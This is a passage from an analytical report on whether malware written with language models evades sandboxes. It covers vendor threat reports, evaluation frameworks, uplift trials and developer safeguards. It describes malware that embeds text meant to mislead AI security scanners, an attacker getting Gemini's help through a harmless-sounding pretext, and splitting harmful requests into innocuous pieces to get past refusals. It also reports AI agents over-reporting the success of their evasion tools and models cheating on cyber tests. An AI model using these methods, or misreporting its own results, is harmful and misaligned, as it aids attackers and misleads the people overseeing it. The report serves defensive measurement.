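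The choice of programs probably explains much more. Sandbox developers can study public tools such as al-khaser and Pafish and fix the weaknesses they expose, whereas GPT-4o's code was new. The poster's own comparison supports this explanation. At least 35% of GPT-4o's compiled programs evaded a default installation of CAPE, against 10% of the programs that Nguyen and colleagues took from Pafish. Al-khaser's rate was similar to Pafish's, with 14 of its 228 checks (6%) evading CAPE in the test by Sui and colleagues.

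The tests of success also differed. The poster includes a control run, but the al-khaser test has no published one, so some of the 17 checks might also flag a real computer as a sandbox.

Later work by the same group suggests this is a real problem. In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) ran 269 checks from public tools in several sandboxes and on three real PCs. Between 1.9% and 7.6% of the checks reported a sandbox when run in one, but an average of 9.1% did so on the real PCs. Many of these false alarms came from virtualisation features that Windows 11 turns on by default. Three PCs with the same hardware are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a positive result from a public check does not prove the check can tell a sandbox from an ordinary computer.

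Malware can combine checks and needs only one that works, so al-khaser can be difficult for sandboxes despite the 7% figure. Each of the four sandboxes missed between 9 and 15 checks, and seven checks evaded all four. If the sandboxes had failed independently at those rates, almost no checks would be expected to evade all four. The seven are close variants of one idea, so the sandboxes appear to share a single weakness. An attacker who knew about it could evade all four, even if none of the other 221 checks worked.

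### A score for comparing sandboxes

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, has tried to standardise comparisons between sandboxes, and adopted version 1.1 of its framework in September 2026. *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven areas to assess, including analysis, resistance to evasion, speed and reporting. Its lead author, Jan Miller of the security company OPSWAT, is not the Miller cited earlier on error bars.

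An evaluator gives each feature 0 points if it is absent, 3 for limited support, 5 for comprehensive support and 10 for exceptional capability. Each area then has a score *s* from 0 to 10 and a weight *w* that reflects the customer's needs. The weighted sum is

*WS* = *s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*w*ₙ,

and the final score is

100 × (*WS* − lowest *WS*) / (highest *WS* − lowest *WS*),

where the lowest and highest values come from the products in the comparison.

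This last step makes a product's score depend on its competitors. Three sandboxes with weighted sums of 300, 330 and 360 get final scores of 0, 50 and 100. If the evaluator adds a poor product with a sum of 100, the first two rise to 77 and 88, which moves the second from "average" to "very good" on the framework's grading scale. If only two products are compared and their sums differ, they always score 0 and 100, however similar they are. The formula cannot score a single product because it would divide by zero.

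The framework's worked example gives a single product a score of 72%, which is the plain average of its six area scores, without the weights. Dividing the product's weighted sum, 311.51, by the highest possible sum, 410, gives 76%. This simpler calculation would also solve the larger problem, that a product's score depends on the other products. Evaluators would still have to agree on the weights, which the framework's suggested profiles describe only as high, medium or low.

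A product with a high score for resistance to evasion can still have a high bypass rate, because the score reflects an evaluator's opinion of the product's features, and a feature can exist without stopping much malware. Miller and colleagues do ask evaluators to focus on outcomes, and they propose a set of benchmark files. They also list Pafish and al-khaser as possible tests but warn that such tools sometimes produce false detections.

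Version 1.1 added the seventh area, which assesses whether a sandbox can treat a language model itself as the sample, by sending it prompts and recording the answers. It does not assess whether the sandbox detects malware that language models write, so a product could do well in this area and still miss all such malware.

The five named contributors work for OPSWAT, VMRay, Venak Security and Malwation. CybersecTools' *OPSWAT MetaDefender Sandbox vs VMRay Threat Analysis and Detection Platform* lists competing commercial products from the first two companies. People who build sandboxes know a lot about testing them, but they also have an interest in which features earn points. Evaluators can partly guard against this by publishing the score for every feature, so customers can apply their own weights.

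### Recording the sandbox

Alrawi and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the papers in their review documented the settings for their runs. Without these settings, another team that gets a different bypass rate cannot tell whether the malware or the sandbox caused the difference, so a study of evasion should record them.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product, version and dates of the runs | A sandbox called Anubis changed several times in five years, which made its reports inconsistent |
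| Type of machine and operating system | Malware may detect imitated hardware or crash on an incompatible system |
| Position of the monitoring tools | Malware can more easily detect tools inside the machine |
| Length and number of runs, and the rule for combining them | A delayed or unreliable payload may appear in only some runs |
| Software, files and simulated user activity | An empty machine can reveal that it is a sandbox |
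| Internet access | Some malware does little without a reply from its server |
| Test of success, including any score threshold | The same run can count as a hidden payload and still receive a malware verdict |

Internet access is especially difficult to reproduce because an attacker's server may disappear between experiments. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (2025) describes a system that can replay a server's responses, so researchers can repeat a run after the server is gone. Researchers without such a system should at least record whether the server responded.

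Operators of commercial sandboxes can change them without telling customers, and researchers cannot record settings that are hidden from them. They can, however, submit a few reference programs alongside the samples, including one that runs its payload openly and one that uses a known form of evasion. If another team later submits the same reference programs and gets different results, the sandbox has probably changed, and the two teams' bypass rates are not directly comparable.

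## What investigators have found in real attacks

Most of the public evidence on how attackers use language models comes from security companies, which see what happens on their customers' computers, and from model developers, which see what people ask their models to do. Neither can count attacks that nobody noticed, so they cannot calculate a bypass rate like those researchers measure in a laboratory. They can report which AI-linked malware attackers have used, and sometimes whether it got past any defenses.

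### AI-linked malware on customers' computers

For its August 2026 study, Unit 42 collected 405 files from VirusTotal, published research and WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' sandbox service. It then searched for them in data from the company's products on customers' systems. Only 12 of the 405 (3%) had appeared on a computer running the company's EDR. Unit 42 describes the other 97% as known only from sandboxes and VirusTotal. They were researchers' demonstrations, files that companies had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware labelled with the name of an AI product.

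The 97% is slightly too high by Unit 42's own figures. Customers' firewalls and computers had forwarded 15 to 20 of the files to WildFire. If those include the 12, customers had encountered up to 5% of the collection.

Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". If so, sandboxes and EDR should catch model-written malware as reliably as other malware. The company's products raised alerts for all 12 files and, according to Unit 42, blocked them all.

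| Malware | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | Several research teams judged the code partly model-written |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster, which gives an attacker remote access | 1 | Unit 42 connects its installer with AI-generated code |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Arrived at the end of an AI-assisted infection |
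| A fake component of a security program | 1 | Arrived alongside lures with AI branding |

(Unit 42's text counts seven FunkSec files, but its list has eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.)

At most nine of the 12 files therefore contain model-written code, and eight of those are versions of one program. The files are closer to two tests of whether the products catch such code than to 12. Even if all 12 were independent, the Wilson interval for 12 detections out of 12 would be 76% to 100%.

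Recipe Lister reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, the most of any file in the study. Its valid digital signature at first made static analysis less likely to flag it, but the verdict from dynamic analysis in the sandbox eventually triggered the block. Nothing in the study suggests that a language model wrote the program.

### What the 3% leaves out

The study does not compare these files with ordinary malware files from VirusTotal, many of which probably never reach Palo Alto Networks' customers either. If 12 of 405 ordinary files also reached customers, AI-linked malware would be no less likely to reach them than other malware. The 3% is also a share of files, not of attacks. One file accounted for most of the alerts, so a single successful program could be used in many attacks while barely changing the percentage.

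The endpoint data cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before publication. Unit 42 does not give the dates of the 405 files, and any that appeared after June 2025 would count as absent from customers' computers. The study therefore cannot show what attackers have done with the models of 2026.

Its definition of AI-linked malware is broad enough to include a program that mines cryptocurrency on a victim's computer and has "ChatGPT" in its filename. Such files count toward the 405 but aren't evidence about model-written code. The eight FunkSec files would be 4% of the files containing such code if there were only 200 of them, and 16% if there were only 50.

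The definition also misses malware that was written with a model's help but shows no trace of it. Investigators usually recognise model-written code by its style, such as long explanatory comments, which a careful attacker could delete. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, much malware already has some link to AI, and a collection of 405 files includes only the cases where someone could detect that link.

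The most important gap for sandbox evasion is in how Unit 42 selected files. It began with files that somebody had already identified as malicious or suspicious, so a program that stayed inactive in every sandbox and passed every scanner would never have entered the collection. Unit 42 lists sandbox verdicts among the data it checked, but it published no count of files that the sandbox had cleared. Like any company, it can search only its customers' computers, which run its products, so attackers may do better on computers with weaker protection or none.

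### Google's reports on AI-linked malware

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks attackers and reports every few months on their use of AI. The November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five malware families with new AI features and marked each as either experimental or observed in operations. The 2026 editions added HONESTCUE in February, and CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM in May. The Hacker News reported that the September edition included DUSTMAKER.

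| Malware | Role of AI | Status | What the AI feature was meant to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A model was to rewrite the malware's own code | Experimental | Antivirus signatures |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model wrote scripts during the attack | Experimental | Nothing described |
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model wrote commands for collecting documents | Used | Nothing described |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's computer searched for passwords and keys | Used | Nothing described |
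| FRUITSHELL | The malware contained text aimed at AI security tools | Used | AI security tools |
| HONESTCUE | A model wrote the code for a later stage | Probably a proof of concept | Static analysis and network monitoring |
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | A model wrote decoy code | Used | Inspection of the code |
| DUSTMAKER | The malware contained text aimed at AI tools | Used | AI security tools |

In the November report, Google said that attackers were now using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. Three of the five families in the report were used this way, including PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine. But PROMPTSTEAL used a model to find and copy files, and QUIETVAULT used one to find credentials. PROMPTFLUX, the family most clearly designed to use a model for evasion, was unfinished. Its developers had switched off some features, and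 Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM are better evidence, because attackers used both against Ukrainian organisations and both contain model-written code meant to disguise them. This code is filler unrelated to the malware's purpose, such as a harmless query that appears 32 times in LONGSTREAM. Filler may mislead static analysis, but a sandbox can still record what the rest of the program does.

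Google published no detection rates for the malware families in its November, February and May reports, and no comparison with versions that lacked the AI feature. The developers apparently intended all of these families to evade detection. Their use in attacks does not show that the disguise worked, because the victim may have had no EDR, or the EDR product may have missed the program for an unrelated reason. In its May report, Google describes this kind of work as often experimental.

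In one passage of the same report, Google mistakenly attributes the rewriting of malware code to HONESTCUE. Its two earlier reports describe this as the purpose of PROMPTFLUX. HONESTCUE prompted a model for code that would download and run another program.

The text hidden in FRUITSHELL and DUSTMAKER is meant to mislead the language models that some security products now use to read suspicious code. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it* describes how the group behind DUSTMAKER filled malware with material meant to discourage AI scanners from examining it. Such text would not affect a sandbox unless a language model interprets the sandbox's log.

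None of Google's families in the table used a model to recognise a sandbox. The closest published case is one of two samples that Unit 42 examined in an earlier article, summarised in Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026). To evade sandboxes, it sent information about the computer to a language model and used the answer to decide whether it was safe to release its payload. The summary reports no test of how often the model's answer was correct. In the other sample, an information stealer, the AI feature did not work, and the researchers called it "AI theater".

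PROMPTSPY is Android malware that uses a model to operate the victim's phone. In May 2026, Hultquist said that similar malware was in the wild but "mostly experimental", according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). His team was waiting for attackers to find something that worked at scale.

### From experiments to automated attacks

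By September, Google had found a large-scale attack that did not depend on new malware. An attacker broke into one organisation's cloud computers and set up AI agents there, which within six hours had collected thousands of passwords and keys belonging to others. CyberInsider reports that Google considered the operation's speed and independence important but saw no new technique in it. The attack may still have been hard to spot because its traffic came from the first victim's legitimate addresses. Google also said it had not yet seen attackers find and exploit unknown software flaws against real targets without human help.

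Two months later, Google reported an attack that needed no human intervention and targeted flaws that software makers had just patched. The attackers' system, on a server they had left exposed, used each patch to identify the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. This does not contradict the September finding, because a patch shows attackers where to look, and unknown flaws have no patch.

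Google's analysts found that the frameworks attackers have so far used for automated attacks of this kind "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make the attacks easier to catch (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The analysts expect stealth to improve as the models do, but the November findings do not yet include evidence of this.

### An attacker's own bypass rate

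*Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, from the security company Sophos, describes a group that used AI agents to develop tools and test them against EDR products from three companies, including Sophos. Sophos investigators found some of the group's test results and linked its activity to known ransomware attacks and data theft.

The group had built nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. The agents first reported that most of them failed, and after several rounds of revision reported that nearly all of them succeeded. Sophos's researchers found that the recorded test output did not clearly support the second report, and they could not tell why.

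The agents may have misread the results, or the records may be incomplete. Either way, the case shows that a reported success rate is weak evidence when the same system writes the code, runs the test and judges the outcome. If 40% of the modules escaped detection, and the agents counted all of those and 90% of the detected ones as successes, the formula given earlier for a faulty test yields a reported success rate of 94%.

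Even a correct count would be hard to use. The attackers repeatedly revised their tools against the same three products, which selects for tools that evade those products as the attackers had set them up, and a vendor can update its product the next day. The count is also for EDR, so it isn't direct evidence about sandboxes.

Sophos discovered the project because some of the group's files triggered alerts on a test computer registered under a customer's account. Those alerts may have come from early versions, so they do not refute the later claim. Measuring the true rate would require running the finished tools again and having someone other than the agents score them.

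False claims of success also occur outside the laboratory. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Counting such programs without testing them would greatly overstate the threat.

### What model developers can see

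Google also develops the Gemini models, so it can see some attackers earlier, when they ask Gemini for help. It usually disables the accounts involved and uses what it learns to train its models to refuse similar requests.

Google's reports describe both refusals by Gemini and failures to refuse. In February, Google reported that a Chinese group known as UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to correct code and do research, but that Gemini would not help the group create capabilities that broke Google's rules. In a case from the November report, Gemini declined to identify weaknesses in a system that an attacker had broken into, then gave useful advice once the attacker supplied a harmless-sounding reason. The attacker later used the same pretext for other work.

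HONESTCUE shows a weakness in refusal tests. The malware's built-in requests to Gemini were for small pieces of ordinary-looking code, and Google considers it unlikely that anyone would judge them malicious without knowing where they came from. The requests in Young and Moody's collections are recognisably for malicious code, so a model could refuse all of them and still supply each part of a program like HONESTCUE.

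Model developers sometimes learn more from a user's account than from a captured malware file. An Iranian group pasted into Gemini a script containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Google has also investigated Xanthorox, a service that its sellers advertised to criminals as an independent AI model. The service actually ran on commercial products, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts it could identify.

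Bans only delay a determined group. In May, Google described attackers who register accounts automatically, cancel them and move on, or who share many accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models through a single service. A count of banned accounts would be a poor estimate of the number of attackers, because one group may use dozens of accounts and several groups may share one. Google's February and May reports don't give such a count. They describe selected cases, so readers can't use them to calculate what share of harmful requests Google noticed.

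Attackers can also avoid a developer's monitoring by running a downloadable model on computers they control. Google suspects that a Chinese group, UNC6508, did this on cloud computers the group had broken into, according to The Hacker News. The system behind the automated attacks in November used both commercial and locally run models. As downloadable models improve, developers' reports will probably cover a smaller share of the attackers who use AI, and the attackers they do cover may be the less careful ones.

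### Attackers who make mistakes

The attackers' carelessness helped investigators in many of these cases. Sophos saw alerts from a test computer, Google found a server that its owners had left exposed, and the Iranian group gave its own secrets to Gemini. Google studied HONESTCUE using samples that a single user had uploaded to VirusTotal, perhaps to test antivirus products.

Attackers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in a report, which makes AI-assisted attacks look easier to detect than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks are conspicuous and 40 are quiet, and investigators find 90% of the conspicuous ones but only 20% of the quiet ones. They will find 54 conspicuous attacks and eight quiet ones, so 87% of the attacks they see will be conspicuous, when the true share is 60%. Google's observation that automated attacks sacrifice stealth for speed may well be correct, but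 investigators would tend to observe the same thing even if many attackers were quieter.

Commercial interests add a further bias. A company that sells protection benefits if customers think AI has created a new danger, but also if they think its products already stop it. Unit 42's study ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the malware it discusses. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's November findings and also promotes a security product based on Gemini. These interests don't make the findings false, and Unit 42 has itself complained that market demand is driving a cycle of hype about AI-enabled attacks, even though Palo Alto Networks sells protection against them. But what a vendor counted deserves more weight than its statement that it blocked everything.

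### Whether existing defences are enough

The main argument for existing defences is that attackers use AI to do familiar things. Unit 42 has seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities, and Google reported in November that intrusions still worked the same way, through stolen passwords and unpatched software. Malware that encrypts files has to encrypt them whether a person or a model wrote the code, so a product that watches for this behaviour has something to detect. The 12 detections out of 12 fit this argument, but they are old, few and closely related, and the company that reported them also made the products that were responsible for them.

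The case for a real change rests on speed, for which the evidence is more recent and more plentiful. The six-hour theft of credentials and the automated attacks on patched flaws both happened in 2026. In May, Google described a North Korean group that had sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check attack programs, work that would be impractical to manage by hand. According to Markovic, the FBI warned in November that since at least August attackers had been using an open-source AI tool, originally made for testing defences, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

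Other signs of acceleration are weaker. FunkSec went through seven versions in six days, which Unit 42 takes as a hint that a model was helping, but a programmer can make small changes and rebuild a program many times a day. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them) in August 2026, compared with about 11 per month earlier in the year and eight per month in 2025. The count does not show how many of these flaws attackers found with AI, and finding a flaw is a different task from hiding malware from a sandbox.

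Both sides could be right, since an attacker can work faster without becoming harder to detect. They disagree about what happens when an attacker can produce new versions of a program faster than defenders learn to recognise them. If a scanner needs two days to recognise each new version, an attacker who releases one a week goes unrecognised for two days out of seven, and an attacker who releases one every two days is never recognised.

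This arithmetic assumes that each version changes whatever the defender uses to detect it. A single static rule caught all 200 varied payloads in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, and rewrites that behave like the original should be no harder for a sandbox to detect. Faster revision threatens sandboxes when attackers can test each version against the product and keep the ones that escape. The group that Sophos caught was trying to do this with EDR.

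On present evidence, AI has made attackers faster, and the automated attacks of late 2026 are a real change from the experimental malware of a year before. Investigators have not published a case showing that a program evaded a sandbox because a model wrote its code, but they could easily have missed one, given how they find cases. Security companies could reduce this uncertainty by reporting how many malicious files their sandboxes first cleared and later reclassified, with separate figures for files that show signs of model-written code.

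## From a bypass rate to an estimate of risk

A bypass rate covers one step of an attack, evading the sandbox. To succeed, an attacker also has to obtain a working program, get it to a victim, pass the remaining defences and do damage. A language model raises the risk only if it makes at least one of these steps easier or faster.

### What five extra points are worth

Suppose model-written programs evade a company's sandbox 40% of the time and programs from existing public tools do so 35% of the time. The language model then adds five percentage points to the bypass rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers a way to estimate how such a difference affects the whole attack. It assigns each stage in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue a probability of success and combines these into an overall probability. The table illustrates this calculation with invented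 percentages.

| Step | With public tools | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| The program works | 80% | 80% |
| It evades the sandbox | 35% | 40% |
| The victim opens it | 10% | 10% |
| It evades EDR | 20% | 20% |
| The attacker achieves the aim | 50% | 50% |
| All five steps | 0.28% | 0.32% |

Out of 10,000 attempts, 28 succeed with public tools and 32 with the model, an increase of one seventh. The increase would be the same regardless of the other percentages, as long as the model changed only the second step. Someone who knew only the 40% figure might attribute all 32 successes to the model.

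Researchers would also need to test almost 1,500 working programs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference between 35% and 40%, whereas the Yokohama poster had 105 programs that compiled.

Multiplying the percentages assumes that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. If the EDR product shares a weakness with the sandbox, it might miss 40% of the programs that evaded the sandbox, even though it misses only 20% of all programs. The chance of a successful attack with the model would then double to 0.64%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* leaves such dependencies to future work, so its estimates could be too high or too low.

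### The other steps

Most of the experiments described earlier used harmless payloads, and a model may refuse a request for a harmful one. An attacker who is refused can switch to an open-weight model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By those figures, a closed model's refusals delay an attacker by months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability.

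Producing working code is harder outside the laboratory. In the Yokohama experiment, the researchers supplied the template that joined the evasive check to the payload. An attacker has to join the check to a real payload, and the two may interfere with each other. The finished program then has to run on a computer with endpoint software. *BypassGym* (2026), an academic benchmark that tests agent-written programs against real endpoint products, found widely varying success rates.

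No sandbox experiment measures delivery, though a model might help attackers more with that than with evasion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that attackers are almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation", research on victims and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). If better-written messages raised the share of victims who open the program from 10% to 15%, successful attacks would increase by half.

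*Toward Quantitative Modeling* points out that preparation, an early stage of an attack, arguably cannot fail, because an attacker can keep working until something is ready. An analyst who therefore enters a 100% chance of success for preparation, both with and without a language model's help, will record no uplift at that stage. Any improvement in the attacker's tools then has to appear as a higher chance of success at a later stage, such as evading antivirus software.

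The effect also depends on who uses the model. The table describes a professional who gets a working program 80% of the time with or without help. Suppose a novice gets one 5% of the time from public tools and 60% of the time with a model. The novice's chance of getting a working program that evades the sandbox rises from 1.75% to 24%, almost fourteen times as high, while the bypass rate of working programs rises from 35% to 40%. For the novice, getting a working program is the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to look for such bottlenecks, where AI could help an attacker most.

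### Cheap attempts and saved time

A low bypass rate can also understate the risk. If each program has a 2% chance of evading a sandbox and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the 100 programs are variants of five ideas, and all variants of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance falls to about 10%.

Failed attempts must also have little consequence for the attacker. An attacker with a private copy of the defender's product can fail 99 times unnoticed. Someone who sends 100 programs to the same company gives its security team about 98 warnings on average, and possibly gives the vendor samples. The repeated-attempt figure is therefore most relevant to attackers who can test in private, as the group that Sophos caught was doing with EDR, or who can spread their attempts over many unconnected victims.

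A model that saves an attacker time provides uplift even if the bypass rate stays the same. If an attacker needs ten hours to write a program and 35% of the programs evade the sandbox, a 40-hour week yields an average of 1.4 evasive programs. If a model cuts the writing time to one hour, the same week yields 14. But if each attack also takes 40 hours of choosing victims, delivering the program and exploiting the access, the time per attack falls only from 50 hours to 41, and the attacker can carry out just 22% more attacks. Faster programming becomes much more valuable if AI agents can also do the other 40 hours of work.

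### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people but not others and compare what they achieve. AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, a research organisation. In it, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

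Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, the model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

In a trial this small, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect. With 40 people in each group and completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on a difference is about 22 percentage points, so a real increase of 18 points would often go undetected. The speed comparison is also weak because it covers only the people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices to finish at all, their times would make the AI group look slower.

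Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so those results can't show whether a model helps. On the easiest attack, novices gained most from AI on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with basic skills and the motivation to continue. Half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so refusals slowed people down.

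Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had a chatbot and up to eight hours. The researchers' instructions to Claude Code contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stalled.

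This is strong evidence that we can learn little about later agents from results with 2025 chatbots. The researchers operated the agent themselves and had no new group of novices, so this is not a second uplift trial. They also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. Real attackers might benefit in the same way, but an experimenter who wants comparable results has to reset the machine between runs, as a sandbox operator does.

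Turning safeguards off changes what a trial measures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The models had no safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial tested what the models could contribute. The RAND participants had to deal with refusals, so their experience was closer to that of a member of the public.

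In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues use a benchmark to study novices instead. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's programs.) They chose eight attack tasks within a novice's reach and split each into harmless-looking steps, to see whether models from mid-2025 would assist. Splitting the tasks addresses the weakness that HONESTCUE exposed in ordinary refusal tests.

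RAND's challenges involved networks, operating systems and software flaws, so they do not measure uplift in sandbox evasion. To measure that, researchers could give novices and professional programmers the same written descriptions of evasion techniques, let a random half of each group use a model, and count the programs that work and evade a sandbox. The programs would need only harmless payloads. Reporting successes per person and per hour, as well as per program, would also show how much time the model saves, which a bypass rate does not measure.

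### Tests by developers and governments

Leading developers test a model's cyber abilities before release and publish some of the results in a system card. These tests focus on finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. Malware that avoids analysis could be part of such an attack, but the threshold does not require it.

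OpenAI's own tests also include reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2%, up from 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Malware analysts need this skill as much as attackers do. The only evasion score in the cyber results is the 52% from Irregular's tasks, which involve monitored computers rather than malware sandboxes.

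Despite their names, OpenAI's "Sandbox Bench" and AISI's SandboxEscapeBench don't measure whether a malware sandbox would detect a file. In Sandbox Bench, a model has to exploit flaws in software such as the tools that run code or read files, and Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether AI agents can break out of the closed environments that hold them.

Anthropic's published summaries have a similar emphasis. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), which deal with software flaws. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports how willing the model was to help with security tasks when it worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards. The model assisted with legitimate and dual-use tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused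 malicious ones least often. Those results concern access to the model and don't show whether the resulting code would evade detection.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a capability level for cyber misuse. It tracks "stealth and situational awareness" separately, under misalignment, where the concern is a model that hides its own behaviour. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, reached the alert threshold for cyber ability but not the critical level. A threshold result can't replace a bypass rate, because a model could reach the threshold through many different skills.

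AISI's tests follow an attack through more of its stages. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the Wilson intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely, at 11–60% and 31–83%.

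These networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Active defenses could lower the success rate substantially. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of triggering an alert that ended the attack, only 19% of otherwise successful attempts would still succeed, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. A careful attacker would trigger fewer alerts, so stealth needs to be measured separately.

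AISI plans to build networks with monitoring, endpoint detection and people or systems that respond to incidents. By late October 2026, its blog listed no post devoted to results from such a network. In a related exercise that did not involve malware, AISI had several models look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so an automatic success count may need a check of how the model succeeded.

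Academic researchers have begun to include defenders in their tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them, so any difference in the attacker's success comes from the defence. *StealthBench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for measuring what an agent achieves but not how quietly it does so, and uses a language model to judge stealth from the agent's whole record of actions. Such a judge can make the same kinds of error as the judges in refusal tests. A log from a real detection product would be better evidence, though only about that product.

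*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how developers can connect test results to risk when arguing that a model is safe. The developer starts with ways the model could cause harm, derives simpler proxy tasks from them and tests the model on those. Sandbox evasion with a harmless payload could be one such task. If the model fails a task that is easier than the real attack, the developer has some reason to think it would also fail the attack, provided the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. Success on the task supports a much weaker conclusion, because the model would still have to complete the other steps of a real attack. The argument from failure can also become outdated quickly, as the RAND challenges did.

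### Safeguards other than refusal

A model's refusals are only one of the safeguards between a harmful request and a useful answer. OpenAI screens conversations with a fast classifier that detects sensitive topics, then passes flagged content to a second model that determines whether to block the answer. OpenAI can also act on an account's behaviour across sessions, because an attacker can divide a harmful project into permissible requests and spread them over several sessions. Depending on the risk, the company may monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more, ask the user to apply for verified access or ban the account.

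Monitoring is difficult because most people who ask about security are not attackers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will flag 95 malicious and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so more than 95% of its flags will be false alarms. A second check and knowing who the user is both help.

Developers have published some figures on how much safeguards disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 was released in June, reported that the model's safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. When the safeguards took effect, a less capable model answered instead. An average over all users does not show the effect on security professionals, who routinely ask about the subjects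 the safeguards cover.

Anthropic loosened the limits for Claude Opus 5 and expected about 85% fewer interventions, according to SecurityWeek. The model could search source code for flaws, but the classifiers still blocked penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) and writing exploits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of tasks that triggered the classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin again while it worked to reduce false alarms.

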